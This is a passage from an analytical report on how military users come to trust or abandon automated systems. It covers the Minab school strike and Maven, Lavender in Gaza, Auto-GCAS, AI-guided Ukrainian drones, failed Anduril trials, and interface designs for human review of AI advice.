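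The US record did not reflect these changes. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, sent CENTCOM data on the building with a code marking it as military. CENTCOM officers then used the agency's data to create the coordinates for the strike.

An analyst noticed that the site was changing and flagged this in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The building came up for review several times afterwards, but nobody updated the record. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors had flagged long-standing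 deficiencies in the system by 2020.

Staff still had chances to catch the error just before the war. US doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, to check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM carried it out. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers also normally recheck planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours, and can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. Nobody has said publicly whether they asked for this at Minab.

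The Pentagon also had fewer staff working to protect civilians. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the internal review said that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20, and that CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. ProPublica had reported in March that the Pentagon dissolved its civilian-protection programme, including a new centre, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority.

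Commanders may also have known about the wider problem. Reed (2026) reports in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* that CNN's sources said senior officials went ahead despite warnings that the database of targets in Iran was badly out of date. This allegation is more serious than that of a missed note because it would mean commanders chose to accept the risk.

These claims rest on very different kinds of evidence.

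| Claim about Minab | Basis |
|---|---|
| The attack "correlated" with US strikes | Testimony by CENTCOM's commander |
| There are reasonable grounds to believe the US committed a war crime | Finding of a UN fact-finding mission, which the US State Department called not credible |
| CENTCOM used outdated data to create the coordinates | Unnamed people briefed on preliminary US findings |
| An analyst flagged the changes in 2019 | Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg investigations |
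| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Unnamed sources speaking to CNN |
| A recent photograph could have prevented the strike | Inference from the visible changes to the site |

### People, old data or Maven?

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other software caused the mistake, and that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying the base was probably a "deliberate target", which staff select in advance from lists built up over decades. They said AI mostly helped to identify unknown or moving targets. On this account, the military didn't need AI to identify the school as a target, because the building had been in its files for years.

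The reporting changed in September, when officials in Bloomberg's investigation cited over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Erfan's headline blames AI, although the article lists over-reliance as one of several causes.

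The March and September accounts are compatible. The March account mainly concerns the source of the false label, a human-maintained database, while the September account concerns why nobody caught it. Staff who expected a flag may have taken its absence as a sign that the record was sound, which would be the same kind of omission error that Skitka's students made when their aid failed to announce an event.

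The students' aid was supposed to announce every event, but Maven may not have been designed to re-review the intelligence behind a target. According to Bloomberg, Palantir, the company that makes Maven, did not add a function for this until after the strike. If the earlier version had no such function, CENTCOM's staff were relying on a safeguard that did not exist. They would then have been wrong about this function even if their general opinion of Maven was reasonable. Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. That statement does not establish whether anyone had told the users that these were not Palantir's responsibilities.

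The effect of the campaign's speed is harder to judge. Analysts had reviewed the building several times since 2019, while no air campaign was under way, and had left the record unchanged. More time for the same kind of review might have produced the same result. Albergotti notes that an internet search could have revealed the school, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Ten more minutes would have been enough for that search, but reviewers would first have needed a reason to look outside the database.

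Maven also combined intelligence into one picture of the battlefield and helped plan attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Both functions could have worked correctly at Minab and still helped send the missiles to the wrong place. If Maven displayed the school as a valid target, this was an AI failure in the broad sense that its output was factually wrong. But a perfect model using the same record would have given the same output, so a better model alone would not have saved the school.

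Updating the database would have prevented the mistake. Much the same fault led to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which involved no modern AI, and this is further reason to put the data first. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to fill the jobs.

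Commanders could also have reduced the risk without correcting the records. A naval base does not move, so they could have delayed strikes on fixed targets with old records until somebody had checked a recent image. Waiting would have sacrificed some surprise, and Iran might have moved people or equipment out of the base. If CNN's report about the warnings is accurate, commanders went ahead without waiting even though they knew that some records were wrong, though not necessarily this one.

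In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He says AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up this type of error. Maven appears to have done this at Minab, where it was not the source of the false assumption but did not flag it either.

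### An inquiry that nobody has published

The Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike. Asked about the school on 20 October, Hegseth said "there's still an investigation ongoing" (quoted in Rupar, 2026). According to Crust News, Bloomberg had reported a few days earlier that the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

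The military also seems to have put off a separate intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* draws on CNN's reporting from July and describes the review as delayed. Crust News draws on the same reporting but says that nobody ordered the review, and quotes an official who told CNN that "there was no detailed analysis conducted".

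Until the report is public, it will be hard to know what "over-reliance on AI" means. It could mean that analysts accepted a specific output from Maven about this building. It could also mean that CENTCOM planned to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours on the assumption that software would make up for missing staff. Training analysts to question Maven's output might help with the first problem but would do little about the second, which commanders would have to solve by changing the plan.

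### More AI as the remedy

CENTCOM responded to the strike by adding AI to its checks. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which also summarises Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. CENTCOM also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

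The public information, such as business listings and recent images, may be the most valuable addition because it does not depend on the target database. A program that only rereads the database can find entries that contradict each other, but it will miss an outdated entry that every linked source repeats.

An automated check could also help analysts spend their limited time on the targets most likely to have bad records. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets have dangerously outdated records. If the software flags 9 of them, along with 5 percent of the targets with sound records, analysts have about 59 targets to review and can give each far more time than if they reviewed all 1,000. But only about one flag in seven will be a real problem, so analysts may come to expect false alarms. One bad record also remains among the 941 unflagged targets. If staff treat those targets as cleared, they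 will repeat the mistake some staff reportedly made with Minab.

Officials told Bloomberg that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and cannot correct the military's authoritative database. An analyst who confirms that a building is a school therefore still depends on somebody else to change the record, as the analyst in 2019 did. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could lead to more deadly errors. CENTCOM has published no figures on how many bad records the new checks have found or missed.

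### Lavender and an error rate known in advance

In the Minab case, as far as the evidence shows, commanders did not know that this particular record was wrong. In Gaza, by contrast, the Israeli military allegedly measured Lavender's errors and decided they were acceptable.

The main account comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call in April 2024. They said Lavender marked people and the Gospel suggested buildings and other structures to strike. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave other residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

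These officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff judged that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved the system for general use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

That check could not catch most of the errors the officers described. Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Many of these people were men, so they would pass the check. A useful review would have needed evidence Lavender did not have, such as a recent conversation or an identification by someone who knew the person.

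The 10 percent error rate is also uncertain. Sampling error is a minor problem, since a sample of 300 would put the true rate between roughly 7 and 14 percent. The definition of a militant matters more. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants. The officers also said the score needed to mark someone as a militant changed over time. Lowering that threshold would add weaker matches, so the error rate in the sample might not have applied a month later.

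The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently. The denial is difficult to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of an AI centre in Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find previously unknown militants, although that officer also stressed that people made the decisions. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the reports of approvals within seconds. Six people cannot describe the whole army, and practice may have differed between units.

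Later reporting puts more emphasis on the orders officers were given. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership had given mid-ranking officers authority to strike thousands of militants and sites that had not previously been priorities. Officers could risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Abraham's sources had described a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians for strikes on junior militants. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said its forces followed the law.

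A hypothetical calculation shows why such a rule could matter more than Lavender's errors. Suppose an army strikes 100 people marked by the software, 10 of them wrongly, and each strike also kills five bystanders, a quarter of the reported limit. The strikes kill 500 bystanders and the 10 people marked by mistake, for a total of 510 civilians. With perfect software, the army would make only the 90 correct strikes and kill 450 civilians, about 12 percent fewer. If it kept the flawed software but changed its orders so that each strike killed half as many bystanders, it would kill 260 civilians, about 49 percent fewer than the original 510.

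The figure of five bystanders is an assumption, and the result would change if most strikes killed only the target. The calculation also leaves out how software and policy work together. The looser rules allowed strikes on many more junior militants, and Lavender could supply their names, whereas an army that must name each one by hand will run out of targets sooner. Stricter orders alone could therefore have reduced deaths, but removing Lavender alone might have done so too.

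If Abraham's sources are right, commanders measured an error rate of 10 percent, expected it and approved Lavender anyway. Their trust in the system would then have been reasonably well calibrated, and "automation bias" is a poor description of their decision. They accepted a level of error that others consider intolerable, and using displays or training to make their trust more accurate would not have changed that. Automation bias could still describe individual reviewers who stopped looking for contrary evidence, although reviewers were following procedure if the army asked them only to confirm that a target was male.

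### Has anyone come to trust these systems less?

There is little evidence about users. One of Abraham's sources expressed more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that the machine "did it coldly", which made the work easier. This reason for preferring a machine is unrelated to its accuracy. Later experiments found that Israeli personnel were more willing to approve strikes based on human intelligence, but the researchers did not measure the same people before the war, so the results cannot show that Lavender's reported errors reduced trust.

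No survey or usage record from CENTCOM's analysts before and after Minab has been published. They might now check Maven's output more often, or they might feel safer because Maven has more checks. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force, which controlled the airspace, restricted the Army's use of Patriot. After Minab, by contrast, CENTCOM kept Maven and gave it more to do. Commanders may have concluded that the database had failed and that software was the quickest way to compensate, so their increased reliance is weak evidence of increased trust.

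Legislators have reacted more visibly. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in the strikes on Iran. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its investigation, and in July lawmakers again demanded the findings, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Most of this pressure concerns the Pentagon's openness and its treatment of civilians, so it does not show that members of Congress lost trust in Maven after the strike.

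There is no public evidence that an allied government restricted its use of Maven or its intelligence sharing with the United States because of Minab or the Chinese ship. An ally that receives a US intelligence report may be unable to tell whether a chatbot wrote it.

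## How do drones and automated aircraft functions gain or lose their users?

Some users can refuse an automated system. A fighter pilot can switch a function off, and a drone unit can leave one model in storage and fly another. These choices show how much users rely on a system more directly than a questionnaire does, although orders, budgets and rival products also influence them.

### A system that takes the controls

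An F-16 pilot can black out in a hard turn, or lose track of which way is up, and fly a working aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is a rule-based function that takes control when such a crash is imminent. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, it combines satellite navigation with a digital terrain map and acts at the last instant. It levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

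Earlier collision avoidance systems only sounded a warning, which cannot help an unconscious pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes three design rules for their replacement, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision came last because pilots can switch the system off, and they will if it keeps interrupting them. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crash that had happened before.

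To avoid needless activations, they measured danger by the time left before impact instead of by height. A jet 500 metres above the ground and descending at 200 metres per second has 2.5 seconds left, while one descending at 20 metres per second has 25. A fixed height limit high enough to save the first pilot would activate needlessly for the second, and a lower one would activate too late for the first.

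Test pilots then helped to set when the system would take over. They flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at their own comfort limit. Afterwards they rated their anxiety, so that the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The tests produced a "nuisance budget", the interval within which the system has to act. It begins when pilots stop regarding a takeover as premature and ends at the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

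Pilots can also see when the system is about to take over, because two arrowheads, called chevrons, move towards each other on their display and meet just before it acts. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the pilots' trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms. The pilots also valued the system's reliability, the chevrons and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their training.

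### Needless pull-ups and the lives saved

Pilots still experience some needless pull-ups. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, quotes a member of a US test squadron who counted three in 1,000 flying hours. Another pilot mentions them in formation or during steep dives, but says pilots can easily override them once they recognise them. These are anecdotes, and test flying differs from ordinary operations, but the rate can be roughly compared with the benefit.

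Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014, or about one aircraft a year. If a fleet flew 100,000 hours a year and had three needless pull-ups per 1,000 hours, it would have 300 of them for each aircraft saved. That ratio would be far worse than that of the vehicle detector, whose alarms were false five times out of six. Pilots tolerate Auto-GCAS because a needless pull-up usually just wastes a few seconds and spoils a manoeuvre, whereas the rare correct one saves their life. How many false alarms users will accept therefore depends on how much harm each one does. A pull-up that ruined an attack run or sent the jet towards another aircraft would do much more harm.

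Counting the lives saved also takes some judgement, because nobody can know what the pilot would have done without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports a disagreement over the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted three saves in that aircraft, while Lockheed Martin counted only one. The manufacturer's figures are therefore not always the highest, but they leave out how many aircraft crashed with the system running.

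Other air forces now want the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. After an F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up the system's installation, and the Americans released new flight software for testing in July, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Israel is buying the system under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December.

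### How the pilots changed their minds

Pilots did not want the system at first. Slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017) trace its development back to at least 1983 and describe "fierce resistance from the pilot community". They also present the crash of a US Army Black Hawk helicopter, which killed 11 people, as a case of reluctance to use automation.

Lyons and other researchers tracked F-16 pilots' opinions from 2015 to 2018. The table gives the findings from Lyons (2021), *Trust Research in AFRL*. The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced a takeover.

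| Year of study | Survey responses | Interviews | Level of trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| Second | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| Third | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS and had heard both good and bad stories about it. Early errors made them more uncertain, and some units flew with it switched off. But errors did not always damage trust. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) found in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that pilots who trusted the system blamed its faults on hardware, which gave them less reason to doubt its decisions about when to act.

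Lyons identifies the turning point as a takeover that saved a student pilot and was caught on video. The recording spread through the pilot community and became "kind of legendary". Most pilots never needed saving, so their own flights gave them little evidence of the system's main benefit, but the video showed it. Pilots also practised with a related function that performs a recovery on request, which let them feel the manoeuvre without coming close to a crash.

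In the second year, pilots worried about a new kind of needless activation. By the third, their trust was very high, although the engineers' fix was still on the way. Pilots understood when the problem would occur and could override the system, which may have mattered more than a quick repair.

The rise in trust is probably real, since it fits the pilots' growing experience and the end of their early confusion. Its size is less certain because the number of survey responses fell by almost half, and pilots who disliked the system may have been less willing to keep answering. Lyons's summary also describes trust in words, without scores. The video, the training and improvements to the system overlapped, so nobody can separate their effects.

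High trust also creates a new danger. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might fly more aggressively if they expected the system to save them, or might use the chevrons to judge how low they could go. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing (firing at ground targets from low altitude). This may make strafing safer if it helps pilots pull up in time, but it may also use up some of the safety margin the designers counted on, because they assumed pilots would fly as before.

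### Target lock on Ukrainian drones

Auto-GCAS acts when the pilot cannot, and AI guidance on small attack drones does something similar when the pilot loses contact with the aircraft. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports that both Russia and Ukraine use AI-powered drones. One Ukrainian model is the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, from the company The Fourth Law.

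A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. The radio link between pilot and drone often fails in the last few hundred metres, because the drone drops behind trees or buildings and gets closer to the enemy's jammers. With target lock, the pilot marks the target on the screen before the link fails. The software records what the marked patch looks like, finds the best match in each new video frame and predicts where it will be in the next. Terminal guidance turns the target's distance from the centre of the picture into steering commands. Since the camera and computer are on board, the drone can finish its attack without the link.

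Jamming can still defeat the drone earlier in the flight. If the pilot loses the video before choosing a target, the drone has nothing to lock on to, and jammed satellite navigation can keep it from reaching the area. A camouflage net blurs a vehicle's outline and makes the vehicle resemble its surroundings, so the pilot may never see it, or the lock may slip to a nearby bush. Fog, darkness and snow also reduce the contrast that the tracker needs, much as bad weather reduced Maven's accuracy.

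An invented example shows how much conditions can change the benefit of terminal guidance. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 lose their link on the final approach, and 30 of the other 40 hit. On a clear day, terminal guidance brings 36 of the 60 to their targets, which more than doubles the total from 30 hits to 66. In fog that breaks most of the locks, the same guidance brings only 12 to their targets, which raises the total by 40 percent, to 42.

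A guidance module's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the weather, the jamming and the stage of flight at which counting began. For example, a manufacturer that counts only drones that locked onto a target leaves out every drone that jamming stopped earlier.

### Why a person still chooses the target

Several makers of these modules leave the decision to strike to a person. Tracking a marked object from frame to frame is easier than identifying it. Russian and Ukrainian forces use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone that picks its own target could hit friendly troops. The pilot may know where those troops are, but the tracker uses only the camera image. Leaving the decision to the pilot also makes it clearer who is responsible for the strike.

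The pilot's choice is a weaker safeguard when software also finds the target. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a report for Radio Svoboda, quotes a Ukrainian user who was delighted that the AI could detect a target from a kilometre away when a person might not see it at all. This helps crews searching for hidden vehicles, but a pilot who approves a target they cannot see has little basis for disagreeing with the software.

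The drone pilot also has to decide before the link drops, because afterwards nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. A fighter pilot can override Auto-GCAS during the manoeuvre, but terminal guidance is most valuable when its user can no longer intervene. Kakissis also reports a warning from Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, that AI may be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027, which would leave people even less to do.

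### Uncrewed boats and aircraft in US trials

Public accounts of failed trials seldom identify one faulty component. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), quoted at length in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, describes a US Navy attempt to launch 30 drone boats in May 2025. The boats used Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. They rejected their inputs and stopped in the water, where they became a hazard to other vessels. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, Navy personnel wrote that company representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added their own warnings. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

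Stopping appears to have been the boats' fail-safe response. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and the boats did, but a boat that stops in the path of other boats is safe only if those boats can avoid it.

Two months later, in another test off California, a drone boat stalled and a second one ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The Reuters journalist David Jeans revealed the collision in August 2025. He also described an earlier accident in which a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water but was rescued. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a mix of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

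Aircraft failures had equally varied causes, where anyone has named one. In November 2025, an Anduril Altius drone released from an aircraft over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida plunged 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The company's Ghost X uncrewed helicopter had crashed during training in Germany in January 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. A mechanical failure damaged the engine of the company's Fury jet in a ground test.

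| Failure | Reported cause | What users did next |
|---|---|---|
| 30 drone boats, May 2025 | Software rejected inputs | Towed the boats in and wrote warnings |
| Collision and capsizing, 2025 | Software, communication between systems, and human error | Paused one software supplier's contract |
| Fury ground test, 2025 | Mechanical failure | Not reported |
| Altius crashes at Eglin, November 2025 | Not reported | Not reported |
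| Altius in Ukraine, by 2024 | Lost links under jamming | Stopped using it |

None of these reported causes is a model mistaking one object for another. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, classes the drones as AI systems because they fly, watch and strike autonomously. That is reasonable for sorting incidents, but it does not show that AI caused the crashes.

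According to Reuters, an Anduril spokesperson called the failures "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and described test failures as a natural and intentional part of development. L3Harris, the supplier whose contract the Pentagon paused, said it stood behind the safety and capability of its software. The Navy declined to comment to Jeans, as did Saronic and BlackSea, the two companies whose boats collided.

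Anduril has a point, because a test programme without failures would probably be too easy. The number of failures means little unless we know how many tests were run and how difficult they were. But this defence is weaker for an exercise in which a failure endangers other crews, and it hardly applies to a weapon that troops already depend on in battle.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth almost $20 million after the collision. The Navy put the office that buys its drone boats under review after a series of setbacks, but that office then invited proposals for larger uncrewed vessels. Buyers had lost confidence in a supplier, and perhaps in their own organisation, but they had not given up on uncrewed boats.

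### Why Ukrainian users dropped Altius

Altius is also a loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area and then dive on a target. Front-line soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that it crashed and failed to hit targets. They stopped using it in 2024 and had not fielded it again by late 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* attributes the failures to Russian electronic warfare, which often cut the drones' communications.

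Anduril replied that its drones had struck a significant number of Russian targets and that the reported problems did not indicate underlying flaws. According to DroneXL (2025), Britain's Defence Ministry said that the Ukrainian Navy had "expressed their satisfaction" with the drones, while Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment. The Navy and the SBU could both be right if the Navy flew the drones where jamming was weaker, or flew a later version. The SBU's decision is still the stronger evidence of how useful the drone was to those soldiers, because they gave up a weapon during a war.

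Ukrainian forces probably had alternatives to the Altius. A Ukrainian deputy prime minister said in November 2024 that Ukrainian manufacturers had made 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front that year, according to Reuters. It is easier to stop using an unreliable imported drone when other models are arriving in such numbers. Giving up the Altius would count as disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense only if it worked better than its replacements, and nothing published suggests that it did.

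### What the abandoned systems lacked

The clearest difference between Auto-GCAS and the SBU's Altius drones is how much benefit users could see. Pilots watched a recording of Auto-GCAS saving a student, while the SBU's soldiers watched Altius drones crash. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, which analysed survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots, found a strong relationship between how useful pilots considered Auto-GCAS and how they used it. The influence could run both ways, since pilots who leave the system on have more chances to see its value.

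Whether users accept a system depends partly on how often it acts needlessly and whether they can override it. Auto-GCAS rarely interferes, and a pilot who disagrees can stop it at once. The crews of the drone boats had no such control because the boats did not respond to commands. An override also limits the damage while users wait for a repair, which helps explain why F-16 pilots stayed loyal to Auto-GCAS despite a known nuisance. It cannot help when a drone has lost its link and is about to miss.

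How quickly a manufacturer must repair a fault depends partly on whether an enemy is exploiting it. Engineers could spend years refining a collision-avoidance system that keeps aircraft from hitting mountains, because the terrain does not change in response. Russian forces can change their jamming whenever a drone begins to succeed, so an update that takes a year may solve a problem that no longer exists. Developers once retrained Maven's models overnight for Ukraine, but fixing a weak radio or an unstable airframe takes more than new training data.

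Comparing one celebrated safety system with a few troubled weapons cannot show how much each factor contributes. Auto-GCAS also had about three decades of development before it entered service, and its users' lives depended on it directly. Once users have dropped a system, even a good repair may not bring them back, because the counts of good and bad experiences in the trust formula stop changing when nobody uses the system. An F-16 pilot could learn from a save in another squadron, but a unit that has stopped flying a drone needs someone else to prove that the new version works under the jamming that defeated the old one.

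## Which changes to interfaces, training and staffing improve reliance?

Unlike an F-16 pilot or a drone unit, an analyst in a targeting cell can rarely choose to work without the software, because it is part of the job. The analyst can only approve or refuse its proposals. Armed forces often present that approval as the safeguard against AI errors.

### What approval depends on

Having a person check each of the software's proposals before anyone acts on it is meant to stop serious mistakes. For this to work, the reviewer needs time to check, evidence that does not come from the software, the skill to judge that evidence, and the authority to refuse. The check can fail if any one of these is missing. For example, an expert with an hour to spare will still miss a false address if every source on the screen copied it from one database.

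| Premise | How it can fail | Changes that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A long queue leaves 86 seconds for each alert | Graded warnings, shifting tasks with workload |
| Independent evidence | Every source repeats the same old record | Showing the age of data, explanations people can check, a second reviewer with separate sources |
| Skill | The reviewer has never seen the system fail | Training on failures, deciding before seeing the advice |
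| Authority | Refusing means defying a procedure or a superior | Rules that protect refusal, lower targets for output |

These premises also matter legally. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* cites Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to take precautions to verify that their targets are military objectives.

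Critics think human approval is often a formality. Writing in Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, calls a person whose sole function is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure". His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It halted so often, and its error messages explained so little, that operators got used to pressing P to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died. The operators had the authority to stop, but nothing on the screen gave them a reason to. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that decision-support software narrows the options before a person reviews them, so the right answer may not be among those the reviewer sees.

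Dickerson also argues that the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight at all, which goes too far as a general rule. In the Chinese ship case, officials who reopened the original intelligence stopped the boarding, though very late. But more human control is not always safer. Kahn points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Human intervention helps when the person has access to information the machine lacks.

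### Deciding before seeing the advice

An analyst who first sees a truck already labeled "launcher" may never form a separate opinion of it. Asking for the analyst's own answer before showing the label makes the analyst examine the picture and keep practicing how to identify what is in it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three slower designs, in which they made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, had to ask for it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

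When the AI was wrong, people using the slower designs followed it 48 percent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time. For people who saw the suggestion at once, the figures were 64 percent and 8 percent. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, so the slower designs prevented less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

Across all questions, people identified the ingredient correctly about as often with the slower designs (57 percent) as with the immediate ones (56 percent). Those averages imply that accuracy on the questions where the AI was right fell from about 72 percent with the immediate designs to 67 percent with the slower ones. Participants also found the slower designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted their system more tended to do worse when it erred. An army that chose an interface based on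 users' preferences might therefore pick the wrong one. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate such designs more readily than consumers do.

Design details matter a good deal. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) had 86 people judge whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a model that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one condition, the model's answer appeared beside the photographs. In another, people answered first and saw the model's answer only if it differed from theirs. The table scales the results to 1,000 pairs.

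| Final errors per 1,000 pairs | Answer shown at once | Shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct AI answer | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong AI answer after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | Not applicable | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The difference in the totals is not statistically significant. The 19 shared mistakes are more informative, because they never triggered a second look. If an analyst and a classifier both mistake irrigation pipes on a truck for launch tubes, this design will not flag the truck for review. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could ask for the model's answer and did so in about 27 percent of cases. When the model was right, they did slightly worse than people who always saw its answer.

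Deciding before seeing the advice also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 335 alerts would use almost three hours of an eight-hour shift, and a crew facing an incoming missile has no time for one. The aircraft-identification tests on cadets and the public had no group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show whether deciding first helped.

### Showing confidence and the age of data

Operators can't judge whether a system is right in a particular case from its overall reliability alone. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for detecting and handling ice on an aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence change with conditions. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were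 more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. Because the participants were trained and under pressure, the result is more relevant to a cockpit or command post than most in this field.

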